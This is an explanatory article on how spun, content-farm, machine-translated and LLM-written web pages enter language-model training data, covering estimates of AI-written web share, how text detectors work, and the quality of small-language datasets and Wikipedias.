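# What low-quality, spun and machine-generated web text does to language models trained on it

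## What are spun, farmed and machine-generated pages, and how do they become training data?

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. Once trained, it can also write text, as the models behind ChatGPT do. Most of the training text comes from the public web, which automated programs called crawlers copy in bulk. The crawlers collect encyclopedia articles, news and forum threads, but also a lot of text that somebody produced cheaply and in quantity, often with no human reader in mind.

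People who build training sets discard most of a web crawl before training, sometimes as much as 99%, according to *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025). Some mass-produced text survives this filtering. Its effect on a model depends on what kind of text it is, and the kinds differ more than the word "spam" suggests.

### Kinds of mass-produced text

A content farm is a site that publishes cheap articles in bulk to draw search traffic and advertising money. The best-known operator was Demand Media, which ran the how-to site eHow. *In Demand* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2010) describes a week that Nicholas Spangler, a laid-off newspaper reporter, spent writing for the company, which was publishing more than 5,000 new pieces a day. Freelancers chose from around 270,000 titles, such as "How to Set Up a Pony Ride with No Ponies", and most paid between $3 and $15. Spangler spent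 three hours on an article about the medicinal uses of a plant called Thuja and earned $15. The article relied largely on a study sponsored by a drug company, and he thought it might be wrong.

Spun text is a copy of an existing article in which software has swapped words or phrases to make the copy look original. The appendix of *Recycling the Web* includes what looks like a real example, about surgery without blood transfusions. The text calls such surgery "a cost-effective different", where the original presumably had "alternative". It also describes lost blood as "missing" and calls a transfusion a "blood transplant". Somebody also inserted the Serbian search phrase "holter ekg cena beograd" (roughly, the price of a heart-monitor test in Belgrade) into the middle of two sentences.

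Bulk machine translation takes even less work. A site owner runs one article through software that translates it into twenty languages, then publishes all twenty versions without reading them. Errors can then go uncorrected, such as "draw a bath" translated as "sketch a bathtub."

Keyword nonsense is meaningless text that contains phrases people type into search engines. Nguyen and colleagues also reproduce an example of this from a real crawl. It begins "Without confusion and insert excel into onenote unscreened Fremont bastardise increases or new plot" and continues in the same way for four long paragraphs. The phrase "insert excel into onenote" appears six times, among more than a dozen other queries about inserting things into PDFs, slides and AutoCAD drawings. A sentence in which Tracey "mutilates his silence very slim" appears twice, once with a query about Microsoft Publisher inserted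 into it and once without. This suggests that the software behind the page probably stored nonsense sentences and added search phrases to them.

The newest kind is the LLM-written page, which a large language model wrote or heavily edited. When the researchers had a model rewrite the OneNote page, it produced a tidy guide with three numbered methods for putting a spreadsheet into a note. Almost none of it can have come from the original, which contained no information beyond its search phrases. The guide also covers the stray queries, ending with advice on inserting images into PDFs. The researchers made this text as synthetic training data, but a site owner who wants traffic can generate the same sort of page for every query on a list.

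"Machine-generated" and "low quality" are different properties. People wrote and edited Demand Media's articles, and many were still thin. A machine wrote the OneNote guide, which is plainly more useful than the page it replaced. When Nguyen and colleagues mixed the best tenth of their rewritten pages into good web text, models' average scores across 22 tests rose by 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on model size. At the two sizes where they tried rewritten pages alone, those pages did worse than the best raw ones. Junk text, meaning text with little worth learning, can come from a person or a program, and studies define it differently.

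### How spinning works

Spinning software works from a template. The notation, known as spintax, puts interchangeable words inside braces, with bars between them:

`{Buying|Purchasing|Getting} a {cheap|budget|low-cost} {camera|digicam|cam} is {easy|simple|painless} for {beginners|novices|newcomers}.`

The software picks one word from each slot. Five slots of three words give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 different sentences, including "Getting a budget digicam is painless for novices." Each additional slot triples the number. A 500-word article with such a slot at every fourth word has 125 slots and about 4 × 10⁵⁹ possible versions.

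Software can write the template. For *DSpin* (2014), Zhang, Wang and Voelker bought a popular tool called The Best Spinner for $77 and reverse-engineered it. The program used a dictionary of 750,114 synonyms, which it downloaded each time it started. The user loads an article and chooses how often to replace a word, and the program fills in the braces with synonyms. It does little to check grammar, so a replacement may not be the same part of speech as the original, as when "alternative" becomes "different".

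The tool's manual recommended changing at least one word in four. Plagiarism checkers look for runs of words that two texts share, and according to the manual, runs shorter than four words produce too many false alarms. Changing every fourth word leaves no shared run of four. Zhang and colleagues tested this with versions of a single article. Spun versions overlapped by 21% to 61% on four-word runs, depending on the settings, and at the heavier settings the overlap was about the same as the 20% between wholly unrelated articles.

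The researchers got around this by comparing only the words missing from the spinner's dictionary, which the software leaves unchanged. Similarity between spun copies then rose above 90% at most of the recommended settings, compared with 28% for unrelated articles. The method requires a copy of a spinner's dictionary. The researchers used it to examine 797 wikis that spammers were already abusing in December 2012, and found that 52% of the English pages were spun. According to their conference slides, 225,000 spun pages fell into 12,700 clusters of related articles. Those wikis were among the worst sites on the web for spam, and the share of spun pages was much lower, at 7%, on GoArticles, a large public article directory.

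### Why anyone makes these pages

Content farms make money from advertisers, who pay for visitors. Poynter (2009) reported that Demand Media used search data and advertising prices to estimate an article's earnings before anyone wrote it. Each article earned very little, so the business was worthwhile only in bulk. MediaShift's *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms* (2010) identified this as the premise that all such companies shared.

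Spun articles mostly don't need visitors, because their purpose is to carry backlinks, which are links to a site the spammer wants to promote. Search engines have long treated links as a sign that a site is worth finding. In one campaign that Zhang and colleagues followed, spammers posted English articles on German and Japanese wikis. The links led to a page about cameras, which linked to adult webcam sites. One seller offered to spin and post 500 articles for $5, or a cent apiece. At that price, and with articles meant for search engines, it hardly matters whether the text makes sense.

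Spun, farmed and machine-generated pages predate language models. *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* describes a large number of spam pages, from a handful of servers in Germany, that software had stitched together from a stock of grammatical sentences. It then reports a search for similar pages in a crawl of 151 million pages from December 2002.

Content farms peaked around 2010, and search engines then began to act against them. In February 2011 Google changed its ranking to push down sites that copied others or offered little of use. The change noticeably affected 11.8% of queries, according to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011). That post never mentions content farms, but the press immediately understood that they were the target, and Weintraub's report in Fortune (2011) was headlined "Google cuts its content farm subsidy". By August the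 update was publicly known as Panda, and Singhal (2011), a Google engineer, announced its extension to every language except Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Now that plain copying was penalized, spammers responded, according to Zhang and colleagues, by making their copying harder to detect, which spinning did well.

Spammers still had to choose between paying people $2 to $8 an hour to reword articles readably and using software that did it awkwardly for almost nothing. Cheap language models, which reached the public with ChatGPT in November 2022, removed this trade-off by producing fluent text for about as little as the software's awkward text had cost.

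In March 2024, Google replaced its policy on "automatically-generated" content with one on "scaled content abuse", which covers unoriginal content produced in bulk mainly to manipulate search rankings, "no matter how it's created". Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) explains that it is no longer always clear whether automation alone produced a bad page. The current policy's examples include AI-written pages, synonym swaps, automatic translation, stitched-together pages and keyword nonsense. Google's separate guidance on generative AI acknowledges that the same tools can be useful to writers.

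A search penalty lowers a page in Google's results or drops it from them, but it does not take the page off the web, so other crawlers can still fetch it. Publishers also have a newer reason to want their pages crawled, which is that the pages may influence AI-generated answers. Google's policy now covers attempts to manipulate those answers as well as rankings, and in 2025 Common Crawl, whose archive feeds many training sets, published a blog post telling businesses that their content needs to exist in AI training data.

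### From web page to model

Common Crawl is a small nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2007 and gives the archive away. Baack, in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, calls it one of the most important sources of training text for large models. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the crawler captured 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks for that month's release, and 0.7 billion of those pages had addresses it had never visited before. Even so, the archive's share of the whole web is "very, very small", according to its main crawl engineer, whom Baack quotes in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024).

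If the crawler captures the OneNote page, text extraction then strips out code, menus and other material around the main text. Language identification sorts the remaining text by language. Filtering drops pages that some rule or score marks as bad, and deduplication drops exact or near copies. Dataset builders differ in the order and strictness of these steps. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how FineWeb, a large open training set, was built from 96 Common Crawl releases. Extraction, language identification and a first round of filters left about 36 trillion tokens (a token is the unit in which a model reads text, usually a word or part of a word). Deduplication within each release cut that to 20 trillion, and further filters cut it to 15 trillion.

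The OneNote page had passed most of the steps in a process of this sort. Nguyen and colleagues found it in a pool that had already been filtered by rules on repetition, length and web address, and deduplicated. The only step left in the standard recipe for that pool was a quality classifier, a trained model that scores pages so that only the top tenth are kept.

Surviving pages go into a mix, often with books, Wikipedia and research papers, in proportions that the builder chooses. Then comes pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. The model starts from random settings. At each point in a text it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts it to give more probability to the token that actually came. Over a text of N tokens, the quantity that training pushes down is

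L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token *t* | all earlier tokens).

Perplexity expresses L in a more readable form, as e raised to the power L. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting the next token is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Every token has the same weight in L, whether it comes from an encyclopedia or from the sentence about Tracey, so training in this basic form does not discount junk. Any discounting has to happen earlier, when somebody selects and mixes the pages.

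Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and follows instructions unreliably. Later stages of training turn it into an assistant. Researchers compare base models using benchmarks, which are fixed tests such as MMLU (school and university questions) and ARC (science questions).

In practice, benchmark scores also determine what counts as good text. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a plain-language companion to the FineWeb paper, acknowledges that "high quality" is poorly defined for training data and that people cannot always recognize it by reading a document. The Hugging Face team therefore trained pairs of small models that were identical except for one step in how their data was processed, and compared their benchmark scores. By that standard, a page is low quality if removing it and others like it raises the scores, even if it reads well.

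## How much of the crawled web is now written by language models?

In August 2026, about 24% of the text pages in Common Crawl contained writing that a language model had produced or edited. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated this from 5.1 million pages in all languages, drawn from 71 crawls going back to January 2019. The share was close to zero before 2022. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

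Other estimates range from 10% to 50%. The low figure comes from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), who ran a detector on 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 crawls. The detector flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, it flagged over a third.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted sites instead of pages. Of the sites that first appeared in its Common Crawl sample between January and July 2026, 20.9% consisted mostly of LLM-written prose. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive and put the share among newly published websites at about 35% by mid-2025.

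The highest estimate comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a May 2026 report by Graphite, a company that advises clients on search traffic. Graphite examined 55,400 articles, all in English. The share of new articles written mainly by LLMs reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

| Source | Sample | Unit | Detector | What counts | Latest figure |
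| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visokay and colleagues | Common Crawl, all languages | Page with 500+ characters of main text | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars on English | Any LLM writing or editing, corrected for detector errors | 23.6% (August 2026) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Common Crawl, English | Page | Open Pangram | Significant signs of LLM writing or editing | 10% (July 2026) |
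| He and Govindan | Common Crawl, English prose | New site, judged on 15 pages | Binoculars | Mostly LLM-written | 20.9% (January to July 2026) |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Internet Archive, English | New page, judged on its longest paragraph | Pangram v3 | LLM-written or LLM-assisted | about 35% (mid-2025) |
| Graphite | Common Crawl, English | New article | Average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | Mainly LLM-written | 49.9% (early 2026) |

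None of these figures covers all machine-generated text. The tools detect patterns typical of large language models. Visokay and colleagues treat everything on the web before 2022 as the human baseline, although it includes spun articles, keyword nonsense and bulk machine translations.

### How detectors work

Web pages rarely show who or what wrote them, so all of these studies rely on software to guess from the text. There are two main types of detector.

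Binoculars is a detector that needs no examples of LLM-written text. It starts from perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Language models tend to write text that other language models predict well, so low perplexity suggests a machine author. Perplexity alone is a poor test, as Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) illustrated in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* by asking ChatGPT for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result had a higher perplexity than typical human writing, because a detector is given only the answer, and without the request "capybara" is unlikely to appear near "black holes".

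Binoculars therefore divides by the perplexity one should expect for that particular text. It uses two closely related models, and its score is

B = Σ log q(token *t*) / Σ Σ p(*v*) log q(*v*).

*q* is the first model's probabilities and *p* is the second's. The outer sums run over the positions in the text, and *v* runs over every token that could come next. The top line measures how badly the first model predicts the actual text. The bottom line measures how badly it would do, on average, if the second model had chosen each token. A low ratio means that the writer's choices were about as predictable as a machine's would have been in the same place. The capybara text makes both lines large, so its score is 0.73, well under the cut-off of about 0.90.

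With this method, Hans and colleagues caught over 90% of ChatGPT's text in their tests while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human text. But in September 2026, He and Govindan generated 67 sites with the newly overhauled AI site builder from Wix, a web-hosting company, and their Binoculars-based method caught none of them. It also missed the sites they made with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The method can also mistake famous texts for machine writing, because models have memorized them and so predict them very well. One of the 2014 sites it flagged was htmlbible.com, which hosts the Bible.

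Pangram, a commercial detector, is of the other type, a classifier that learns from labelled examples. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes how it is trained. For each human text in the training set, the developers have a language model write a counterpart, called a synthetic mirror. They train the classifier on these pairs, run it over a much larger pool of human writing, and collect the texts it wrongly flags as machine-written. They then add those texts and new mirrors of them to the training set for the next round.

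Pangram seems to hold up better against new models. It correctly sorted all 1,320 pages in a test by He and Govindan, half of them from the new Wix sites and half from 2014. They still used Binoculars for the main study, because it cost about $300 to run on 100,000 sites, while Pangram would have cost over $100,000. Pangram also publishes a free version, Open Pangram, which both Visokay and colleagues and the Pew researchers used. Four of the five studies therefore rely at least partly on one developer's detectors, and a blind spot in those detectors would affect all four.

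Publishers can also try to evade detectors with humanizers, which reword LLM-written text much as spinning software reworded copied articles to get them past plagiarism checkers. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on research abstracts and found that they caught fewer than 4% of machine rewrites that had been humanized. Nobody knows how many web publishers use humanizers, but any who do would make the measured shares of LLM-written text lower than the true ones.

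### From flags to a share

A detector's errors matter more when what it looks for is rare. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 sites are LLM-written, and that a detector flags all of them and 1% of the human-written ones. It flags 500 sites correctly and 95 wrongly (1% of 9,500). About one flag in six is wrong, as He and Govindan point out, even though the detector correctly classifies 99% of human-written sites.

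Anyone who knows the error rates can correct the total. Sensitivity is the share of LLM-written pages that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of human pages that it leaves alone. Flags come from both groups:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

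In the example the flagged share is 5.95%, so the true share is (0.0595 + 0.99 − 1) / (1 + 0.99 − 1) = 5%. If the detector instead misses 28% of LLM-written sites, a more realistic rate, it flags 360 sites correctly and 95 wrongly, or 4.55% in all. This raw figure is closer to the true 5% because the missed sites and false flags partly cancel, but about one flag in five is wrong.

The correction is accurate only if the error rates used in it are, and detectors have different error rates on web pages than on test sets. Visokay and colleagues set the threshold of Open Pangram, a free detector, so that it would flag 1% of human text on a standard test. They then ran it on crawls from before 2022, when almost any flag had to be false, and it flagged 4.5% of English pages. Correcting that figure with a 1% false-positive rate and an assumed sensitivity of 72% would give an estimate that about 5%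 of the old web was LLM-written. The researchers also ran Pangram 4, the company's paid detector, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged, which indicates that Open Pangram's flags were mistakes.

Visokay and colleagues measured false positives on those old crawls separately by language, page length, domain type and level of linking. Nobody has a labelled collection of LLM-written pages from the real web, so they took sensitivity from benchmarks. There, the free detector caught between 66% and 100% of English LLM text, depending on the test, but only 36% of text in other languages. They used a statistical model to combine these measurements into one estimate of the LLM-written share, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%.

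That interval understates the uncertainty. If the detector flags more pages in 2026 than in 2021, either LLM-written text has spread or the detector now mislabels more human pages, and the flags alone can't distinguish the two. The researchers assumed that the error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Under that assumption, 15 versions of the model gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with no shift gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot that let the false-positive rate keep drifting, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, and the pilot data could not rule this version out. The second detector, Binoculars, did not help much because it did little better than chance on real web pages.

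The share of web text written by language models has almost certainly risen a lot. The Pew team ran Pangram's commercial detector on pages from seven crawls and found a similar upward trend, with almost no pages flagged before ChatGPT. The exact share in 2026 is less certain.

### Why the figures differ

The share of machine-written text differs most between the whole web and its newest pages. A crawl in 2026 mostly captures older pages, many of which predate ChatGPT. Using the same detector on the same July 2026 sample, the Pew Research Center classified 10% of all pages as machine-written, and 35% of the pages dated after November 2022. The second figure is close to that of Dolezal and colleagues, who looked only at new pages. However, it rests on a small and perhaps unusual group, since only 10% to 15% of pages carry a machine-readable date, according to Pew's methodology. Blogs and news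 sites are more likely to have one than a plumber's home page.

The gap between Pew's 10% and the 33% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages is more puzzling, since both used Open Pangram on Common Crawl. Correcting for the detector's errors explains little of it. With Pew's false-positive rate of about 1% and a sensitivity of 72%, the 10% becomes (0.10 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.72 + 0.99 − 1), or 12.7%.

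The choice of pages and text matters more. Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about 42% of all captures, and they stripped out menus and footers. Pew's researchers kept the short pages and fed the detector all the text on each page. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the detector would have flagged 13% to 19% of English captures if they had done the same, which is still above 10%. Pew probably also used a stricter threshold, since its detector flagged only 1% of old pages rather than 4.5%. The longer pages are the relevant ones for training data, so the higher estimate is more useful, though it depends more on modelling.

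Counting sites gives yet another result, because a site with ten pages counts as much as one with ten thousand. For example, He and Govindan found 18 sites whose advertising income went to a single account. Each covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and together they held over 290,000 posts.

The studies also disagree about how much machine involvement makes a page count as machine-written. Visokay and colleagues include pages that a person wrote and a model revised. He and Govindan mostly don't. They had models polish the pages of 328 human sites and checked that their method still classed nearly all of them as human. Some detectors flag even lightly polished text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged 80% of recent research abstracts after light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 49%. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), a news report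 on Graphite's study, cautions that many articles are now joint work of this kind. In Graphite's sample, however, Pangram labelled only 1.9% of articles as AI-assisted, and GPTZero labelled only 6.4% as mixed.

Arithmetic explains some of the difference between Graphite's plateau and the accelerating growth in the whole crawl. If half of all new pages are LLM-written and most old ones are not, the LLM-written share of the crawl keeps rising as new pages replace old ones. If a fifth of the crawl turns over each year, that share gains 0.2 × (50 − 10) = 8 percentage points in a year when it is at 10%, and 5 when it is at 25%. A flat share among new pages therefore produces slowing growth, so it can't explain the acceleration that Visokay and colleagues measured.

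Something outside Graphite's sample must account for the rest, unless the detector's false-positive rate drifted and part of the acceleration is an artifact. Site owners may have started using language models later for shop pages, service pages and other text that isn't an article. Some have also started using them on existing sites. He and Govindan compared pages from before and after ChatGPT's release on 34,172 sites that had enough of both. The later pages scored clearly more machine-like on 14% of the sites, compared with only 1% when the dates were shuffled at random.

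He and Govindan's series even falls, from 25.0% of new sites in early 2025 to 20.9% in 2026. They suspect that Binoculars is missing text from newer models, and they present all their figures as lower bounds. Missed detections are less likely to explain Graphite's plateau, because its three detectors missed at most 5% of test articles by GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

### Where the pages are

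LLM-written text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the domains linking to a site. In the lowest tier, which holds 90% of all domains, 27.5% of pages contained LLM-written or LLM-edited text. In the top tier, several hundred domains such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6% did. Differences in language, page length and domain type explain hardly any of this gap. The two lowest tiers accounted for almost four-fifths of the total increase in LLM text since December 2021.

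The estimated share of pages written by language models also varies by domain type. It was 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .edu and .gov. The share was 33% for pages solely in English and 17% for pages with no English, though the second figure ranged from 13% to 18% depending on the model, because the detector is so weak outside English.

The poorly linked part of the web includes small businesses as well as spam. Visokay and colleagues' examples from the lower tiers include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. Likewise, He and Govindan found many LLM-written sites for plumbers and clinics, often with little more than a form for booking appointments. A roofer's LLM-written "About us" page has little training value, but it probably isn't false or deceptive.

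The crawl also contains successors to the content farms. About 80% of its mostly LLM-written sites had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors, compared with 60% of the others. Some sites still sell backlinks. One group of 32 sites, all running the same code, carried no advertising. They published generic articles on topics such as jewelry and science, with links to sites that were paying for better search rankings through a Russian network called SAPE. Some publishers also take over abandoned domains. CGS.org once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic posts on topics from weather to tattoos.

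### What the pages are like

Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about LLM-written text. For each belief, they measured a property of the web in 33 monthly samples and checked whether it rose or fell with the share of text written by LLMs. The results supported two of the six beliefs.

LLM-written pages are more alike in meaning than other pages. The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers representing its content and scored the similarity of pairs, where 1 means identical. LLM-written pages averaged 0.070, about a third higher than the 0.053 for the others. Both scores are very low, as expected for random pages on unrelated subjects, so the web has become somewhat more repetitive but not uniform.

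LLM-written pages are also more cheerful, with an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other pages. Chatbots tend to write in an upbeat tone, but part of the difference may come from who uses them. If businesses use language models more than hobbyists do, LLM-written pages will include more sales copy, which was already cheerful when people wrote it.

The study found no significant rise in false statements, which most of the US adults it surveyed had expected. A model extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 paid annotators looked them up. The share of refuted claims fell slightly as LLM-written text spread (a correlation of −0.19), but the change was well within what chance would produce. This is weak evidence of safety because each annotator handled only five pages, so the test covered at most 250, or about eight a month. Most pages in any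 month were still written by humans, which would have diluted any extra errors on the LLM-written ones. The test would probably have detected a large increase in falsehoods but could easily have missed a moderate one.

Dolezal and colleagues also found no significant changes in the number of outgoing links, in how repetitive each text was, or in how similar the texts were in style, which they measured by comparing three-letter sequences. Cruder counts do show a change in style. In pages dated after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes and words such as "delve" and "testament" became about twice as frequent between 2023 and 2026. The "it's not just X, it's Y" construction nearly tripled, to about 2.4 uses per 10,000 words.

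### From crawled pages to training tokens

The LLM-written share of a model's training text can differ from the LLM-written share of crawled pages, because models train on tokens and long pages supply most of them. Visokay and colleagues found LLM writing or editing on 30% of pages with 300 words or more, and on about 15% of the shortest pages. If the short, medium and long pages in their sample average 100, 225 and 1,000 words, the pages written or edited by LLMs make up 24% of all pages but contain about 28% of the words.

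Adding older material, however, lowers the LLM-written share of a training mix. FineWeb pools crawls from many years up to 2024, so most of its text predates ChatGPT. Books and papers lower the share further, especially if builders repeat them. Mixing equal parts 2026 crawl and pre-2022 text would lower it from 28% to 14%.

Filtering can move the share much further in either direction. Basic rules against junk do not remove LLM-written text. He and Govindan applied a set of filters designed for training data before judging any site, and a fifth of the new sites that remained were mostly LLM-written. A quality classifier then keeps only a small part of what is left, and the final share depends on how much of each kind of text it keeps. If 28% of the tokens in a crawl are LLM-written, a classifier that keeps 10% of the human tokens and 5% of the LLM-written ones lowers the LLM-written share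 to 16%. If the classifier scores fluent, tidy prose highly and keeps 20% of the LLM-written tokens, but still 10% of the human ones, the share rises to 44%.

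## What does mass machine translation do to models in smaller languages?

Free translation tools have been online since 1997, and they made it cheap to machine-translate web pages in bulk. English has so much other text that these pages hardly matter. In a language with few writers online, they can be a large part of the text a crawler finds, and therefore of the text a model learns the language from.

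### Counting languages to find translations

The detectors in the previous section look for the style of large language models and work poorly outside English. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for machine translation by counting the languages in which a sentence appears. Human translation costs money, so if a trivial sentence appears in ten languages, software probably translated it.

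Thompson and colleagues started from ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs from 32 Common Crawl releases between December 2017 and February 2020. Its builders used a program called LASER to convert each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then paired sentences from different languages whose numbers were close. Thompson's team merged pairs that shared a sentence. If one pair matches "hello" with the Spanish "hola" and another matches it with the Portuguese "olá", the three sentences form one set. After removing repeats, the team had 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

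They then checked whether translations in larger sets were worse. CometQE, a model trained on human ratings of translations, scored large samples in eight language directions, such as English to German.

| Languages in the set | Share of all sentences in sets | Average quality score | Average length in English | English sentences classed as conversation or opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
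| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 104 characters | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86 characters | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71 characters | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 60 characters | 40.1% |

Translation quality fell steadily in all eight translation directions, and sentence length did not explain the drop. Of the web sentences that have a translation, 57.1% belong to sets of three or more languages.

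A low CometQE score doesn't prove that a machine translated the text, since mismatched sentences would also score badly. Two other observations make machine translation the likelier explanation. LASER rated the sentences in large sets as closer matches, and in a separate test it rated the output of commercial translation systems as closer to the original than human translations. The builders of ParaCrawl, another collection of sentence pairs, also told the researchers that removing text produced by common translation plug-ins eliminated most of their pairs in small languages that popular translation systems support.

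Sentences in small languages tend to belong to larger sets. The average set size was 4.0 for the ten languages with the most text in the collection and 8.6 for the ten with the least. A set of eight sentences contains at most one original, so at least seven are translations.

It is harder to establish how much of all the text in a language this represents. About 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had a counterpart in at least one other language, and the share was higher in many smaller languages. Thompson and colleagues could not calculate this share for the 36 smallest languages, because ccMatrix's builders had published total sentence counts for only 54 languages. Their conclusion that machines produced much of the web in small languages is therefore an extrapolation for those 36. It also applies only to languages that translation software supports, which excludes most of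 the world's languages.

The web pages translated into the most languages are poor to begin with. In English, sentences that appear in many languages are shorter and easier for a language model to predict. When the researchers searched the web for 100 of these sentences classed as conversation or opinion, most came from articles that needed little expertise or effort to write, such as six tips for new boat owners or a piece on deciding to be happy. The English showed no sign of being a translation. It looks as though content farms cheaply produced English articles for advertising money, then machine-translated them to earn a little more. Smaller languages then get some of the worst English web text, with translation errors added.

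### What small-language training sets contain

Few people who build multilingual datasets can read most of the languages in them. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) had 51 volunteers read about 100 lines from each of 205 single-language collections in five public datasets. Less than half of the sample was usable in 87 of the collections, including 15 where none of it was. Much of the "Hawaiian" text in mC4, a dataset for training language models, was in Twi, a language of Ghana.

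These problems were easy to miss in overall averages. About 93% of mC4 sentences were acceptable when languages were weighted by size, but only 72% were when all languages were weighted equally. A developer checking a random sample of mC4 would mostly see text in English, Russian and a few other large languages, and nearly all of it would be acceptable.

The audit doesn't show how much of the text was machine-translated. The volunteers were told to forgive translation mistakes if the meaning came through, and they had no label for text in the right language that sounded unnatural. Clumsy machine translation could therefore pass as correct, so the reported share of usable text is probably too high.

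English training sets contain machine translation too. The largest source of text in C4, an English dataset made from an April 2019 crawl, is Google Patents, which uses machine translation to put foreign patents into English. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that more than 10% of the patents in C4 came from offices that require a language other than English, such as Japan's. That is an upper limit on the machine-translated share, because some offices also accept translations from applicants. Scanning software had misread words in some of the older patents, so their translations were based on faulty text.

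C4's 156 billion tokens dilute the patents, but small languages have much less text to dilute bad translations. Suppose a site publishes 50,000 badly translated pages in each of twenty languages. Those pages make up 0.05% of the total in a language with 100 million other pages in the crawl, but a third in a language with 100,000 other pages.

### Small Wikipedias

Dataset builders usually treat Wikipedia as good text, and some train quality filters on it. For a small language, it may also be one of the few sizable public sources. Yet its text can be very poor, as it was in Greenlandic, an official language with about 60,000 speakers. In September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. According to the committee's comment, reposted online as *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades.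 Most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental Greenlandic translation software, and later tools such as Google Translate, had often produced nonsense, which the only active administrator had to find and delete.

The closure does not remove the articles from existing datasets. A translation model trained on them would learn earlier translators' mistakes as if they were correct Greenlandic, and its own output could then end up on the web.

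In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) ran the kind of filters normally used on web crawls on every Wikipedia except the English one. The filters removed 29% of the articles but only 12% of the characters. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60% of its 33,819 articles as exact duplicates, many of which contained only the word for "Reference". The Cebuano edition lost 80% of its 6.1 million articles, mostly near-copies produced by a bot.

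These were mainly template pages, which are much easier to catch than machine translations. Translation tools sometimes leave whole sections untranslated, and the filters did catch that. The Assamese article on Alexander Fleming, for example, was mostly a copy of the English one, and a filter could spot the Latin letters. That filter would have missed the article if the tool had translated all of it into bad Assamese, because the letters would have been right. Tatariya and colleagues write that such text is hard to deal with in small languages without human judges.

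A small Wikipedia can be good. Of the languages with the least available data, 113 have editions in the study's top quality tier, which the researchers take as a sign of dedicated moderators. Larger editions still have problems with machine translation, even though the software has improved. Holwerda (2026), in *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia*, quotes a 404 Media report that editors had restricted contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI, because the translations had introduced errors.

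### Harm and benefit in trained models

Most of the evidence that bad translations harm models is indirect. Kreutzer and colleagues compared their ratings with the performance of a translation model trained on two of the audited datasets and similar data. Across 21 languages, the model tended to translate better into English from languages whose data had a higher share of correct sentences (a rank correlation of 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The amount of data correlated more strongly with performance, at 0.66. The product of the two, which estimates the number of correct sentences, had the strongest correlation, at 0.73.

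The auditors also worried about sentence pairs that look like translations but state different facts. In one pair, the English sentence names Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK, and the Dutch sentence names Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. A translation model trained on enough of these pairs may learn to change the facts while keeping the grammar.

Tatariya and colleagues did train models, on Wikipedia text with and without their filters. The models trained on filtered text mostly matched or beat the others despite having less data, and the gains were largest for the lowest-quality Wikipedia editions. This is better evidence that junk articles do harm, but the junk was mostly templates and text in the wrong script. Neither study isolates the effect of unnatural, machine-translated prose.

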